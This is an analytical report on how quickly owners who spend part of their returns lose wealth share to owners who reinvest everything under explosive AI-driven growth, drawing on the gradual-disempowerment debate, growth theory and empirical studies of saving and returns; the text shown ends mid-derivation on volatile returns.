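# How fast owners who consume lose ground to owners who reinvest when growth is explosive

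## The question and the compounding arithmetic behind it

Suppose two owners earn the same percentage return every year, and one spends part of it while the other reinvests everything. Both get richer, but the spender owns a shrinking share of their combined wealth. At familiar returns, this takes lifetimes. An owner who starts with nine-tenths of the wealth, earns 5 percent a year and spends half of that return would take about 180 years to fall to one-tenth. Some economists think growth could become far faster once machines can do all the work that people now do, and the rates under discussion run from 10 to 100 percent a year. The question is whether the spender would then fall behind over generations, years or months.

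The question comes out of a dispute about AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose their hold on the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. On their account, these systems serve people largely because they need people to run them, and machines that do the work more cheaply remove that need. They wrote that getting each AI to do what its designers intend is "not sufficient" to prevent this. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, found the economic part of the argument unconvincing. He granted that people will stop earning wages, but argued that they will still own the machines. All income then becomes capital income, and an aligned AI can invest it on the owners' behalf. He expects economic power to concentrate among fewer humans rather than leave human hands altogether. Later he imagines a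 few clear-sighted owners who hand their money to an AI that shares their values and let it compound. He accepts that such owners "should be able to maintain their fraction of global wealth".

That seems right for owners who reinvest everything, but it leaves open what happens to owners who also want to live on the money.

### Obedient machines and unequal spenders

To isolate that question, this section accepts the optimists' assumptions about AI and assumes that property is secure. AI systems do all the work, and each one obeys its owner completely, invests as well as any other AI would and keeps nothing for itself. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Davidson's post, objected that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, which is a fair objection to the optimistic story but doesn't change the arithmetic. All owners earn the same percentage on their wealth, pay the same taxes and suffer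 no sudden losses. They differ only in how much they spend.

Philip Trammell lists nearly the same conditions in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He argues that with equal taxes, equal saving, equal returns and no wealth shocks, inequality after full automation would settle at some very high level. If some people kept saving more than others, for whatever reason, it would keep growing, because in his automated economy accumulating capital no longer corrects inequality by lowering returns and raising wages.

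An AI that does an employee's job is still property. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call artificial labour "labour-like in production but capital-like in accumulation" because it does the tasks a worker would do, yet an investor can buy more of it and collect what it earns. They ask when savings from machine income can pay for further automation without workers' savings. The case here is past that point, since nobody earns a wage. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves.

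In this report, a *principal* is the person, group, firm or state that an AI acts for and whose wealth it manages. The *return* is what a unit of capital earns in a year, after depreciation, as a percentage of its value. A technical note on growth by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gives the example of an economy that needs two dollars of machines to produce one dollar of output a year. If those machines also lost a tenth of their value each year, their owners would earn 50 percent before depreciation, and the return would be 40 percent. The *saving rate*, written s, is the fraction of income that the owner reinvests. A principal's *wealth share* is its fraction of all wealth.

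Wealth therefore grows at the saving rate times the return. An owner who earns 40 percent and reinvests half of it grows by 20 percent a year. Growth theorists usually write the same relation before depreciation, with growth equal to the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses formulas consistent with this relation for an economy growing at a constant rate. If depreciation is 10 percent, the owner in the example earns 50 percent before depreciation and saves 60 percent of that (0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20), whereas the saving rate as defined here is 50 percent. Anyone borrowing a saving rate from that literature has to convert it first.

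A *consuming principal*, or consumer, keeps spending part of its returns or wealth on things that produce no further returns. A *reinvesting principal*, or reinvestor, puts all or nearly all of its returns back into productive capital. The definition of a consumer requires continued spending because an owner who stops spending also stops losing ground. An argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano depends on whether owners stop spending.

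### From growth rates to shares

Follow the ratio of the reinvestor's wealth to the consumer's. Over a year the top of the ratio grows by one factor and the bottom by another, so the ratio itself grows by the factor

q = (1 + reinvestor's growth) / (1 + consumer's growth)

If both owners earn a return r, and the reinvestor saves all of it while the consumer saves a fraction s, then q = (1 + r) / (1 + sr). Other spending rules, such as spending a fixed share of wealth each year, change the growth rates used to calculate q.

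Write k for the ratio at the start. With q constant, the ratio after t years is k × qᵗ. The two shares add up to one, so

consumer's share = 1 / (1 + k × qᵗ)

The consumer's share of the total follows a falling S-curve over time. It is almost flat while the consumer owns nearly everything, steepest when the two owners own equal amounts, and almost flat again once the consumer owns little, approaching zero without reaching it.

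A consumer with 90 percent of the wealth faces a reinvestor with a ninth as much. When the consumer is down to 10 percent, the reinvestor has nine times as much. Going from one-ninth to nine is an 81-fold change in the ratio, and at a factor of q a year it takes

years = ln 81 / ln q, or about 4.39 / ln q

The 90 and 10 percent thresholds are a convention that researchers often use to time the spread of a new technology. A fall from 99 to 1 percent would take a little over twice as long.

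Now take a return of 10 percent, with the consumer spending half. The reinvestor grows at 10 percent and the consumer at 5, so q is 1.10 / 1.05, or 1.0476. Its logarithm is 0.0465, and 4.39 divided by 0.0465 gives about 94 years. Starting from 100 units of wealth in all, the course runs like this:

| Year | Consumer's wealth | Reinvestor's wealth | Consumer's share | Growth of total wealth over the next year |
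|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 305 | 108 | 74% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 1,174 | 47% | 7.7% |
| 75 | 3,495 | 12,719 | 22% | 8.9% |
| 94 | 8,832 | 77,788 | 10% | 9.5% |

The consumer's share falls by about 0.4 of a percentage point in the first year. Around year 47, when the two owners hold equal shares, it is falling by almost 1.2 points a year.

The formula also gives the q needed for a given speed. For the consumer's share to fall from 90 to 10 percent within a century, q must be about 1.045. The same fall requires a q of about 1.16 within thirty years and 1.55 within ten. For it to happen in one year, q must be 81, which means the reinvestor's wealth would have to grow by a factor 81 times as large as the consumer's.

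Suppose both owners earn 100 percent a year. The reinvestor's wealth doubles every year, while the consumer spends its entire return and its wealth stays constant. Then q is 2, and the consumer's share takes 6.3 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent. In this set-up, any faster fall, let alone one within months, requires returns above 100 percent, a consumer who spends some of its capital, or a reinvestor who earns a higher rate of return than the consumer.

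All figures assume that returns compound once a year unless stated otherwise. At a rate of 10 percent, this choice hardly matters, since continuous compounding would cut the 94 years to 88. At 100 percent, again with half spent, it matters a good deal. The fall takes about 15 years under annual compounding and about 9 under continuous compounding, because a 100 percent rate compounded continuously multiplies wealth by 2.72 in a year rather than by 2. A forecast of "100 percent growth" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies the type of compounding.

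### The older literature on patience

In 1928, long before anyone applied the idea to AI, Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would end up divided into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved a strong version, in which the most patient household owns the entire capital stock after some finite time. This is harsher than the S-curve above, where a consumer who always reinvests part of its return always keeps some capital. But Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, find that an economy where capital and labour are substitutes can also settle into a state where less patient owners still hold some capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy to that state.

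The closest precedent for the share formula comes from finance. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey work on which traders a market rewards in the long run. In their simplest example, the traders are equally patient but forecast differently. Each period multiplies the ratio of two traders' wealth shares by a factor that depends on how well each forecast the outcome, so the logarithm of the ratio changes by addition. If the traders instead had the same forecasts but different patience, the factor would be the fraction of wealth one carries forward divided by the fraction the other does. In the worked example, a consumer who starts the year with 100 ends it with 110, spends 5 and carries forward 105, or 95.5 percent of the 110. The reinvestor carries forward everything, so the factor is 1 divided by 0.955, or about 1.048, which matches the q found earlier.

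Blume and Easley also report a more general result about rules that set both how much a trader saves and what it buys. If only one trader uses the rule with the fastest expected growth in wealth share, that trader ends up with all the wealth. A rational trader can lose everything to an irrational one. So the consumer in the example need not be making a mistake, since it may understand the arithmetic and still prefer to spend.

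Thomas Norman, an Oxford economist, found that under logarithmic utility and some further conditions, shares of consumption follow the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. In that equation, a type's share rises if it grows faster than the population average and falls if it grows slower. When the equation is applied to wealth, the average growth rate itself keeps rising.

Total wealth grows at the average of the two owners' growth rates, weighted by their shares. In the worked example, this rate starts at 5.5 percent, because the slow-growing owner holds nine-tenths of the wealth, and reaches 9.5 percent by year 94. In an economy where output grows in proportion to capital, output accelerates in the same way, even though technology and returns have not changed. The consumer's wealth grows at a steady 5 percent, so the gap between its growth rate and the world economy's widens from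 half a percentage point to 4.5 points.

While consumers own most of the wealth, a forecast of overall economic growth is a poor guide to how fast reinvestors' wealth will grow. An economy growing at 5.5 percent can include a reinvestor whose wealth is growing at 10 percent.

### What a head start buys

A consumer who starts with more wealth than the reinvestor stays ahead for longer, but that time is proportional only to the logarithm of the lead, measured as the ratio of their starting wealth. In the worked example, a consumer with 90 percent of the wealth has nine times as much as the reinvestor, who catches up after about 47 years. If the consumer starts with 99 percent, or 99 times as much, catching up takes about 99 years. With 99.9 percent it takes about 148. Every tenfold increase in the lead adds roughly 50 years, and every doubling adds 15.

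At higher growth, the same lead disappears much sooner. When q is 2, a tenfold lead lasts 3.3 years. A reinvestor who starts with a millionth of the consumer's wealth then catches up in about 20 years, compared with nearly 300 in the slower example.

The saving rate matters more than the starting lead. If the consumer with a 10 percent return reinvested three-quarters of it instead of half, their share would take 191 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent instead of 94. A hundredfold increase in the starting lead would add about the same delay.

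This is in slight tension with Trammell, who puts those who "start out richest" first among the people who will inherit the earth, ahead of the most patient. The difference arises because Trammell expects the rich to have access to investments with higher returns, so a large fortune would raise an owner's growth rate as well as their starting point. If returns are equal, a more patient owner still overtakes a richer one, but it takes longer.

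### A smaller share of a larger total

An owner can lose share while growing richer. After 94 years the consumer in the example is 98 times as rich as at the start. It spent 4.5 units in the first year and can spend about 440 in the ninety-fifth, nearly five times its entire original fortune. An owner who cares only about its own standard of living has little reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power while their influence over the economy shrinks, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

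Davidson suggests that a state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them draw only the interest each year. He describes the result as "economic alignment that self-perpetuates". If the recipients together held 90 percent of all wealth, earned 10 percent a year on it and drew all the interest, their income would never fall. But their wealth would stand still while that of reinvestors grew at 10 percent a year, and their share of all wealth would drop to 10 percent in about 46 years. The plan would work as a pension, but to preserve the recipients' say in where the economy's resources go, it would also need a rule that made them reinvest a good part of the interest.

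A falling share of wealth can also mean an absolute loss, because it buys less of anything in fixed supply. Trammell estimates that owners of natural resources receive around 5 percent of world income, and thinks this share may stay low for a long time. Total wealth grows 866-fold over the 94 years of the example. If output keeps pace and the resource share stays constant, payments for the use of natural resources grow 866-fold too. Because the supply of land is fixed, the rent on an acre rises by the same factor, while the consumer's income rises only 98-fold. That income then rents about a ninth as much land as it did at the start, and the consumer's share of total wealth has fallen by about the same proportion. Kulveit and colleagues name competition with AI systems for land, energy and raw materials as one route to absolute disempowerment. If every AI obeys its owner, the consumer is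 competing for these resources with other owners who spent less.

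## Three ways of spending, and why faster growth does not always speed the loss

The 94-year fall depends on the consumer spending half of whatever it earns. If its return rises tenfold, so does its spending. Many owners spend differently. A foundation may pay out a set percentage of its assets every year, and a person with settled tastes may spend much the same sum however rich they become. These habits are hard to tell apart at ordinary returns, but they lead to very different outcomes at explosive ones.

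### Half of income, a share of wealth, or a fixed sum

When the consumer spends half its income, every extra point of return adds a full point to the reinvestor's growth and half a point to the consumer's. The factor q, by which the ratio of the reinvestor's wealth to the consumer's grows each year, is (1 + r) / (1 + r/2). It is 1.048 at a return of 10 percent, 1.130 at 30 percent and 1.333 at 100 percent. The fall from 90 to 10 percent of all wealth then takes 94, 36 and 15 years. Here faster growth does speed the loss, though only up to a point. However high the return, q stays below 2, so the fall always takes more than 6.3 years. (That floor is a product of compounding once a year, and continuous compounding removes it.)

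Now take an owner who spends 4 percent of its wealth at the start of each year. It carries the other 96 percent forward and earns r on that, while the reinvestor earns r on everything. The return cancels:

q = (1 + r) / (0.96 × (1 + r)) = 1 / 0.96 = 1.0417

With that q, the fall from 90 to 10 percent takes about 108 years, whether the return is 2 percent, 10 percent or 100 percent. A higher return makes both owners richer sooner but does not change the speed of the loss.

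American foundations come close to this rule because the law typically makes them spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year. Trammell expects that minimum to become "close to meaningless" once returns are many times higher, and it would certainly stop holding back a foundation's growth. But if a foundation paid out 5 percent at the start of every year, its share of the combined wealth it held with a full reinvestor would still fall from 90 to 10 percent in about 86 years, whether both earned 5 percent a year or 100.

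The fixed sum works differently. Suppose an owner starts with wealth W and spends C at the end of every year, never more. Divide its fortune into two parts. A fund of C/r earns exactly C a year, so it can pay for the spending for ever without growing or shrinking. The owner never touches the remainder, W − C/r, which compounds at the full return. Full reinvestment would have turned W into G × W, where the growth factor G is (1 + r)ᵗ after t years. Dividing the owner's actual wealth by that amount gives its relative position:

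relative position = 1 − C/(rW) × (1 − 1/G)

As G grows, the last bracket approaches one, and the position settles at

1 − C/(rW)

If C is 4 percent of starting wealth and the return is 10 percent, the fund takes up 40 percent of the fortune and the owner's position settles at 60 percent. With a 30 percent return, the fund takes up 13 percent and the position settles at 87 percent. With a 100 percent return, it settles at 96 percent. Faster growth makes this loss smaller because the owner needs less capital to pay for the same consumption. An owner who starts with 90 percent of all wealth would keep at least 84 percent forever, even at a 10 percent return.

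All this requires C to be less than rW, the owner's income in the first year. If the two are equal, wealth stands still and relative position shrinks towards zero. If C is larger, the owner eats into its capital and the money runs out after

years = ln(C / (C − rW)) / ln(1 + r)

An owner who earns a 10 percent annual return and spends 12 percent of its starting wealth every year runs out of money in about 19 years. If the return is 30 percent and the spending is the same, the owner's wealth keeps growing and settles at 60 percent of the wealth of an owner who started with the same amount and reinvested everything.

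| Yearly spending | Return | First-year spending, % of starting wealth | Years for share to fall from 90% to 10% | Relative position after 20 years | Relative position in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of income | 10% | 5 | 94 | 39% | 0 |
| Half of income | 30% | 15 | 36 | 9% | 0 |
| Half of income | 100% | 50 | 15 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 4% of wealth | 10% | 4 | 108 | 44% | 0 |
| 4% of wealth | 30% | 4 | 108 | 44% | 0 |
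| 4% of wealth | 100% | 4 | 108 | 44% | 0 |
| Fixed sum | 10% | 4 | Never | 66% | 60% |
| Fixed sum | 30% | 4 | Never | 87% | 87% |
| Fixed sum | 100% | 4 | Never | 96% | 96% |

At a return of 8 percent, half of income is also 4 percent of wealth, and an owner would spend the same amount in the first year under all three rules. What rich people spend today is therefore weak evidence of what they would spend at a return of 100 percent. To tell the rules apart, an observer would have to follow the same owners through large changes in their wealth or returns.

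### What a planning owner would choose

Economists have a standard account of an owner who chooses its spending by looking ahead, and Econ-ARK's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility*, a set of notes from economists at Johns Hopkins University, derives it step by step. The owner knows the return and wants the greatest total satisfaction over time. It compares a dollar spent now with a dollar invested and spent next year. The invested dollar grows to 1 + r dollars. Against that, the owner gives next year's satisfaction a little less weight, and if it will be spending more by then, each extra dollar will add less. Under the best plan the two uses of the dollar are worth the same. When the owner has no wages, its spending under that plan is a constant share of its wealth, and both grow at roughly

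growth = (return − impatience) / curvature

*Impatience* is the yearly rate at which an owner discounts future satisfaction. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also count the chance of death in this rate, since nobody enjoys savings they don't live to spend. *Curvature* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. Doubling an owner's spending halves the value of one more dollar at a curvature of 1, and cuts it to a quarter at a curvature of 2. An owner with high curvature sees little point in being much richer later than now, so it spends more now when returns are high.

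Two of the rules in the table are special cases. At a curvature of 1, growth is the return minus impatience, so the owner spends a constant share of its wealth whatever the return. An owner who counts next year's satisfaction at 96 percent of this year's spends exactly 4 percent. At a curvature of 2 with no impatience, growth is half the return, so the owner spends about half of its income. This approximation gets worse as returns rise. At a return of 100 percent, wealth grows by 41 percent a year in the exact solution instead of 50, and the fall from 90 to 10 percent takes about 13 years instead of 15.

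A higher return makes the owner richer over its lifetime, which is a reason to spend more today, but it also increases the reward for waiting, which is a reason to spend less. The dividing line is a curvature of 1 because the two effects cancel there. Above 1 the first effect is stronger, so the share of wealth that the owner spends rises with the return.

When curvature is below 1, the formula can give impossible results at high returns. With a curvature of 0.9 and an impatience of 1 percent, it has wealth growing faster than the return once the return passes about 10 percent, which no owner can manage while spending anything. Econ-ARK rules such cases out because the owner can always improve its plan by postponing its spending again, so the problem has no proper solution. In practice, this owner would be hard to distinguish from a reinvestor. Somebody who looks like a moderate saver at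 a return of 5 percent could become a reinvestor at 30 percent without any change in taste.

No owner in this family would keep to a fixed sum below its income. Even an owner with infinite curvature, who can't bear any change in its spending, would spend its whole income every year. Spending less than that for ever leaves a growing fortune that nobody enjoys, so a planner who cares only about consumption, and always wants more of it, would never do it. An owner who does keep to such a sum either has all the consumption it wants or values wealth for its own sake.

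The formula also gives the growth gap between two planners. If they have the same curvature and differ only in impatience, the gap is the difference in impatience divided by the curvature, so it does not depend on the return. Suppose one has an impatience of 1 percent and the other 5 percent, both with a curvature of 1. The more impatient owner takes about 113 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent of their combined wealth. With a curvature of 2, it takes about 226 years.

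If they differ in curvature instead, the gap widens as the return rises. If both have an impatience of 1 percent, and the reinvesting side has a curvature of 1 and the consuming side 2, the same fall takes about 103 years at a return of 10 percent, 35 at 30 percent and 13 at 100 percent. A few points of impatience can matter as much as curvature in a slow economy, but they matter very little by comparison when capital doubles every year.

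When one owner is more patient but has a higher curvature than another, the return determines whose wealth grows faster. With no impatience and a curvature of 2, an owner's wealth grows at half the return. With an impatience of 5 percent and a curvature of 1, it grows at the return minus five percentage points. The patient owner's wealth grows faster only when the return is below 10 percent. At a return of 30 percent, the impatient owner's wealth grows by 25 percent a year and the patient owner's by 15 percent. So the owners who save the most when growth is slow may not be the ones who gain ground when it is fast. Yan (2008) reached a similar conclusion about investors in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*. In his model, an investor's survival depends on a single index that combines patience, risk aversion (the same number as curvature in this kind of model) and the accuracy of the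 investor's beliefs.

Economists often use the formula in reverse, to infer returns from growth. Chow and colleagues assume growth of 30 percent a year, a curvature of 1 and an impatience of 1 percent, and get an interest rate of 31 percent. This inference needs care when owners are unequal and face risk, as in a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his baseline, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. The formula still holds for a single owner, provided that "return" means what that owner earns. But a cautious owner who held only safe assets in such an economy would lose ground quickly even without spending anything.

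### Does spending keep up with wealth?

Spending may level off because people can have enough of a good. Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, models an economy in which every good has a bliss point, an amount beyond which more of it adds nothing. If people start with enough capital, they consume the bliss amount from then on, even when capital accumulates beyond any use they have for it. A planner in this model therefore chooses the fixed-sum rule.

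Saint-Paul also let people differ in impatience. If the most patient are patient enough, everyone below some critical level of impatience ends up satiated and everyone else ends up with negligible wealth. This is close to Ramsey's own wording of his conjecture, which Mitra and Sorger (2013) quote in *On Ramsey's conjecture*: "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In their proof, which assumes no bliss point, only one household is left with capital. With satiation, a group of fairly patient owners can keep its wealth.

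There is some evidence of satiation in household budgets. Saint-Paul cites work by Moneta and Chai on Engel curves, which plot spending on a type of good against income. Many of the curves peak or flatten out, but they also move over time. In the 1968 data, spending on leisure services peaked at a certain income, but in later data it did not. He thinks this is probably because the range of things sold under that name had widened. People in his model can also avoid satiation, since they can tire of any one good but never of variety.

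In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Economists there would find that satisfaction levelled off towards a ceiling as people got more horses. No number of horses would give anyone the equivalent of a middle-class life today, so the products invented since must have raised the ceiling.

One might expect this to favour heavy spending, but for a planner it does the reverse. If better things to buy are on their way, money is worth keeping until they arrive. In Trammell's version of the formula, what matters is spending per product, so the growth rate of the product range adds to the growth the owner aims for:

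growth = (return − impatience) / curvature + growth of the product range

With a return of 30 percent, a curvature of 2 and no impatience, an owner facing a fixed set of goods grows their wealth by 15 percent a year. If the range of products widened by 10 percent a year, the owner would aim for 25 percent. Against an owner who reinvests everything, their share of the pair's combined wealth would then take about 112 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent, instead of 36. In a paper on the same idea, Trammell argues that people can tire quickly of today's goods and still save a great deal (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, 2023).

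Concern for status similarly gives an owner reasons both to spend and to save. An owner who wants to outspend its rivals can never have enough, because its target rises with their spending. But Trammell points out that such an owner also has a reason to save, since it will need money to compete when everyone is richer. He says the same of people whose tastes grow more expensive with habit.

Land can also make spending keep up with wealth, since its rent can rise as fast as world output. Trammell imagines quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. An owner of capital who has to rent the beach will spend more every year, even if its tastes are modest. An owner who bought the beach early can live there without losing share if the price rises in line with total wealth. Buying a beach transfers wealth to the seller without using anything up, so consumers as a group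 lose ground only if the seller is a reinvestor.

The effect of longer lives is less clear. A lower chance of dying makes people less impatient. At a curvature of 1, removing a 1 percent yearly risk of death adds a percentage point to planned growth. Longer lives also mean fewer handovers to heirs who might splurge, and Trammell names periodic splurges as an important limit on how long family fortunes have lasted. If one heir every thirty years spent half the fortune, the family would lose as much ground as if it spent 2.3 percent of its wealth every year, and its share would fall from 90 to 10 percent in about 190 years at any return. But the pursuit of longer lives could also increase spending, because medicine that prolongs life could absorb almost any sum, and people are unlikely to tire of extra years as they tire of extra meals.

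Spending on large projects has no obvious ceiling either, since a monument, a charity or an expedition can take as much money as its backer has. Some projects, however, are really investments. Trammell remarks that if governments forced the rich to spend a minimum each year, some might "spend" on research and development. Money put into a laboratory that earns a return counts as reinvestment, even if the owner calls it spending.

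Evidence on how spending varies with lifetime earnings falls between the two extremes. *Consumption, Savings, and the Distribution of Permanent Income* (Straub, 2019) used a survey that follows American households over time to separate the lasting part of their labour income from temporary changes. It found that consumption rises with lasting income at an elasticity of about 0.7, so a household with 10 percent more lasting income consumes about 7 percent more. The elasticity would be 1 if households spent in step with their wealth and 0 if they spent a fixed sum.

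It is tempting to treat 0.7 as most of the way to 1. For shares of wealth in the long run, it behaves more like 0. When spending rises more slowly than wealth, it takes a smaller and smaller fraction of the fortune, and the total loss has a limit. The algebra is the fixed-sum case again, applied to wealth raised to the power 1 − e, where e is the elasticity and C is now spending in the first year. With continuous compounding, relative position settles at

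(1 − C/(rW)) raised to the power 1/(1 − e)

For an owner who starts by spending 4 percent of its wealth, an elasticity of 0.7 gives a final position of about 18 percent at a return of 10 percent, 62 percent at a return of 30 percent, and 87 percent at a return of 100 percent. An owner who started with nine-tenths of all wealth would keep a majority at all three returns. With an elasticity of 0.9, the final positions are 0.6, 24 and 66 percent. The difference between the two elasticities therefore matters much more at a return of 10 percent than at 100 percent.

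The true figure for wealthy owners may well be above 0.7. Straub measured consumption during working life, and he suggests that better-off households may be saving for later expenses such as college fees, medical care and gifts to charity, which would still reduce an owner's fortune. His income measure also excludes returns on capital, which are the only income left once machines do all the work. And because his estimate comes from comparing American households with one another, using it to predict how a single owner will spend as its wealth multiplies a thousandfold is a large extrapolation.

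However, private people spending on themselves seem least likely to keep spending half their income when returns are very high, which is when doing so would make them lose the most ground. At a return of 100 percent, an owner who spends half their income must increase that spending by 50 percent every year, or 58-fold in a decade. Someone who now lives on $200,000 a year would have to find uses for more than $11 million a year. New products might arrive fast enough to make that attractive, but then an owner who plans ahead would have reason to wait for even better ones. Spending half is easier to believe where a rule requires it. A state that promises its citizens half of each year's returns will pay out half at any growth rate, whether or not they want to buy more.

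## What wealthy owners have actually spent and earned

The richest American households have saved at a rate close to that of the consumer in the worked example, who reinvests half of its return. In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) compared the growth in each household's net worth between 1983 and 1989 with its income, using 728 working-age households from a Federal Reserve survey. The typical household in the bottom fifth by income saved 1 percent of its income, compared with 24 percent in the top fifth and 51 percent in the top 1 percent. The estimate for the top 1 percent has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

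Temporary income could produce the same pattern, since people who have a good year tend to save part of the extra income. Dynan and colleagues therefore regrouped the households by the income predicted from their income six years earlier. The top 1 percent still saved about 46 percent. Excluding business owners also made little difference.

Tax records give a lower figure. *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (Saez and Zucman 2016) estimates each group's saving as the change in its wealth from year to year, minus the part that came from asset prices. Over the century to 2012, the bottom 90 percent by wealth saved around 3 percent of their income, the next 9 percent about 15 percent, and the top 1 percent 20 to 25 percent. The families in each group changed from year to year, so these rates describe wealth groups rather than a fixed set of families.

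By either measure, the American top 1 percent consume part of their returns. At a 10 percent annual return, an owner who reinvested 51 percent of it would take about 96 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent of the combined wealth of that owner and another who reinvested everything. An owner who reinvested 22.5 percent would take about 60 years.

### Saving by not selling

The two estimates differ partly because they treat capital gains differently. Suppose an owner has $100 of shares, receives a $2 dividend and spends it, while the shares rise in value by $5. If the gain is ignored, the owner's saving rate is zero. If the gain counts as both income and saving, the rate is $5 out of $7, or 71 percent. If it counts as saving but not as income, the rate is $5 out of $2, or 250 percent.

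The share formula should use the 71 percent figure, because the owner's wealth grew by 5 percent on a total return of 7 percent. The survey figure of 51 percent may be too high, because it divides the growth in net worth by reported income, which leaves out gains on assets the household hasn't sold.

The reason the price rose also matters. If the company kept some of its profit and built a factory, the owner has reinvested through the company, and Saez and Zucman count such retained profits as household saving. If investors just paid more for the same profits, the owner has a larger share of wealth but the economy has no more capital.

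Fagereng, Holm, Moll and Natvik (2021, revised 2025) studied Norwegian registers and found that richer families do not actively save a larger part of their income, according to *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025). Richer families' total saving is higher only because the assets they already hold rise in price. In some years the richest families' active saving was negative.

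Llanes and colleagues think the result depends on ranking families by wealth, which puts many retired people and young heirs near the top. When the Norwegian study ranked families within age groups, the wealthiest of those aged 30 to 59 did save more actively. Llanes and colleagues also studied American households aged 48 to 62 in 2022, dividing each household's wealth, including pension rights, by everything it had earned from work. The ratio was about 0.25 for the lower-earning 60 percent and 1.01 for the top 2 percent. Without unrealised capital gains, the figures were about 0.20 and 0.71, so gains account for less than half of the difference in this test.

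The Norwegian finding matters for an owner's share of wealth even if the rich are no thriftier than anyone else. A family that lives on its dividends and keeps its shares reinvests every capital gain without deciding to. If explosive returns came mainly as rising share prices, an owner would have to sell something to spend them, so doing nothing would mean reinvesting them.

Taxes also favor owners who reinvest. In *The distribution of capital gains in the United States*, Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2025) find that 45 percent of capital gains go to the top 1 percent, and that owners pay an effective tax of only 5 percent on gains because they sell so little. An owner who sells to pay for consumption loses this advantage. Suppose the consumer earning 10 percent had to sell shares to spend half its return, and paid a 20 percent tax on everything it sold. Its wealth would grow by 3.75 percent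 a year instead of 5, and its share of wealth would fall from 90 to 10 percent in 75 years instead of 94.

### Larger fortunes earn more, mostly by taking more risk

The calculations so far have used the same return for every owner, but actual returns have differed. The French economist Thomas Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the fund. According to Trammell, Piketty attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

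*Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) uses administrative data on the balance sheets of every Swedish household from 2000 to 2007. Eight years of returns are too noisy to reveal a long-run average, so the paper estimates what each household could expect to earn from the assets it held. This expected return exceeded the return on safe assets by 4.5 to 5 percentage points for households between the 30th and 90th percentiles of wealth, and by 8.3 points for the top 0.01 percent.

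*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) measures the returns that people in Norway received from 2005 to 2015. The average return on net worth, after inflation and weighted by wealth, was 3.8 percent. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned 18 percentage points more than people at the 10th, or 10 points more after tax. Much of this gap comes from interest on debt, because people at the 10th percentile owe more than they own. They therefore have no positive share of wealth to lose. For financial assets alone, the gap was 1.6 points.

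The two teams disagree about the cause. Bach and colleagues found no sign that rich Swedes were better investors. They earned more because they held more of their wealth in assets that fall when the whole market falls, and investors earn a premium for bearing that risk. Larger American foundations also earned more over 28 years, but their exposure to the stock market explained the whole difference. This casts some doubt on Piketty's explanation for the endowments, though universities may have had opportunities that foundations lacked.

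Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk matters but think skill does too. Some Norwegians persistently earned more than others even on insured bank deposits, where higher returns can't be a reward for risk. After allowing for wealth and risk, they found lasting differences in individuals' returns, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points a year. If one owner earned the average 3.8 percent, another consistently earned 5 points more, and both reinvested everything, the first owner's share of their combined wealth would fall from 90 to 10 percent in about 93 years.

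Part of the disagreement concerns private companies, which have no market price. The Norwegian team, Fagereng and colleagues, divided a company's profit by its value for tax purposes, while the Swedish team estimated its value from the prices of comparable listed companies. When the Norwegian team tried a method similar to the Swedish one, their results barely changed except at the very top, where returns came out lower. The case for skill is therefore weakest for the largest fortunes, which matter most here. American estate records also point towards risk. Saez and Zucman found that returns within each type of asset were much the same for small and large estates, although the largest earned more interest after 2008.

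Size can also raise returns because managing investments well takes much the same effort whether the fortune is large or small. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, imagine someone who could earn 5 percentage points more by researching investments full time. That would bring in an extra $50 million a year on a billion dollars, but only $500 on $10,000, which is less than an ordinary job pays. Data on Swedish twins provide some evidence that size itself matters. The link between wealth and expected return was as strong within pairs of twins as in the whole population, so family background cannot explain it. Twins' returns also resembled each other, which suggests that lasting personal traits matter too.

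If every owner had an obedient AI that invested as well as any other, owners would no longer differ in investing skill, and most of the fixed cost of managing money would disappear. They would still differ in how much risk they are willing to take, and they might still have unequal access to private companies.

### Volatile returns compound more slowly

Taking more risk raises the average return, but a single fortune compounds at a lower rate than that average. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 40 percent or lose 20 percent in any year. Its average return is 10 percent a year. But a good year and a bad year together multiply the money by 1.40 × 0.80, or 1.12, which works out to growth of only 5.8 percent a year.

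In general, if the return is m + v in good years and m − v in bad ones, two typical years multiply wealth by

(1 + m + v)(1 + m − v) = (1 + m)² − v²

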